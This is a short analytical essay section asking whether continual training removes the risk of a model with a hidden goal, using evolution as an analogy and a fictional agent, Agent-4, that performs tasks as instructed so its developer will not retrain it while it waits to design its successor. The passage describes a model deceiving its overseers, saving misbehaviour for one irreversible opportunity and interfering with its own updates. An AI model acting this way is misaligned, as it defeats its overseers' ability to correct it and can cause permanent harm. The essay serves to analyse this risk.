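### Does a hidden goal need an end to training?

One traditional worry about advanced AI seems to depend on a line between training and deployment. The worry is that a model with a hidden goal will behave well during training, to avoid being changed, and then pursue the goal once training is over. If training never ends, a model that pursued its hidden goal on any given day would get a bad score, and the next update would make it less likely to do so again.

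The usual reply is that continual training moves the line between training and deployment but doesn't remove it. An update can only come after the action it corrects. A model acting on day 90 has had 89 days of training, and for that one action it is effectively a frozen model on its first day of deployment. This matters little if the action is a misleading report, because the company can correct both the report and the model, but a later update can't undo permanent damage. The model might also use that action to interfere with the updates, after which nothing would correct it.

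Evolution is a rough comparison. Natural selection has never stopped acting on people and selects only for reproduction, yet people use contraception because their surroundings changed faster than selection could change them. Likewise, an agent whose work kept changing might have goals that suited last month's training better than today's.

Continual training therefore protects much better against frequent misbehaviour than against misbehaviour saved for one big opportunity. Graders have many chances to notice and correct an agent that exaggerates its results every day, but none with an agent that is still waiting to misbehave. Agent-4 waits in this way while it is still being trained. It does most of its tasks as instructed, because OpenBrain would notice if it stopped being useful and would train that behaviour away, and it waits for the chance to design Agent-5. Its copies think about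 50 times as fast as a person, so even with daily updates, each can do roughly 50 days' worth of human thinking before the next correction.
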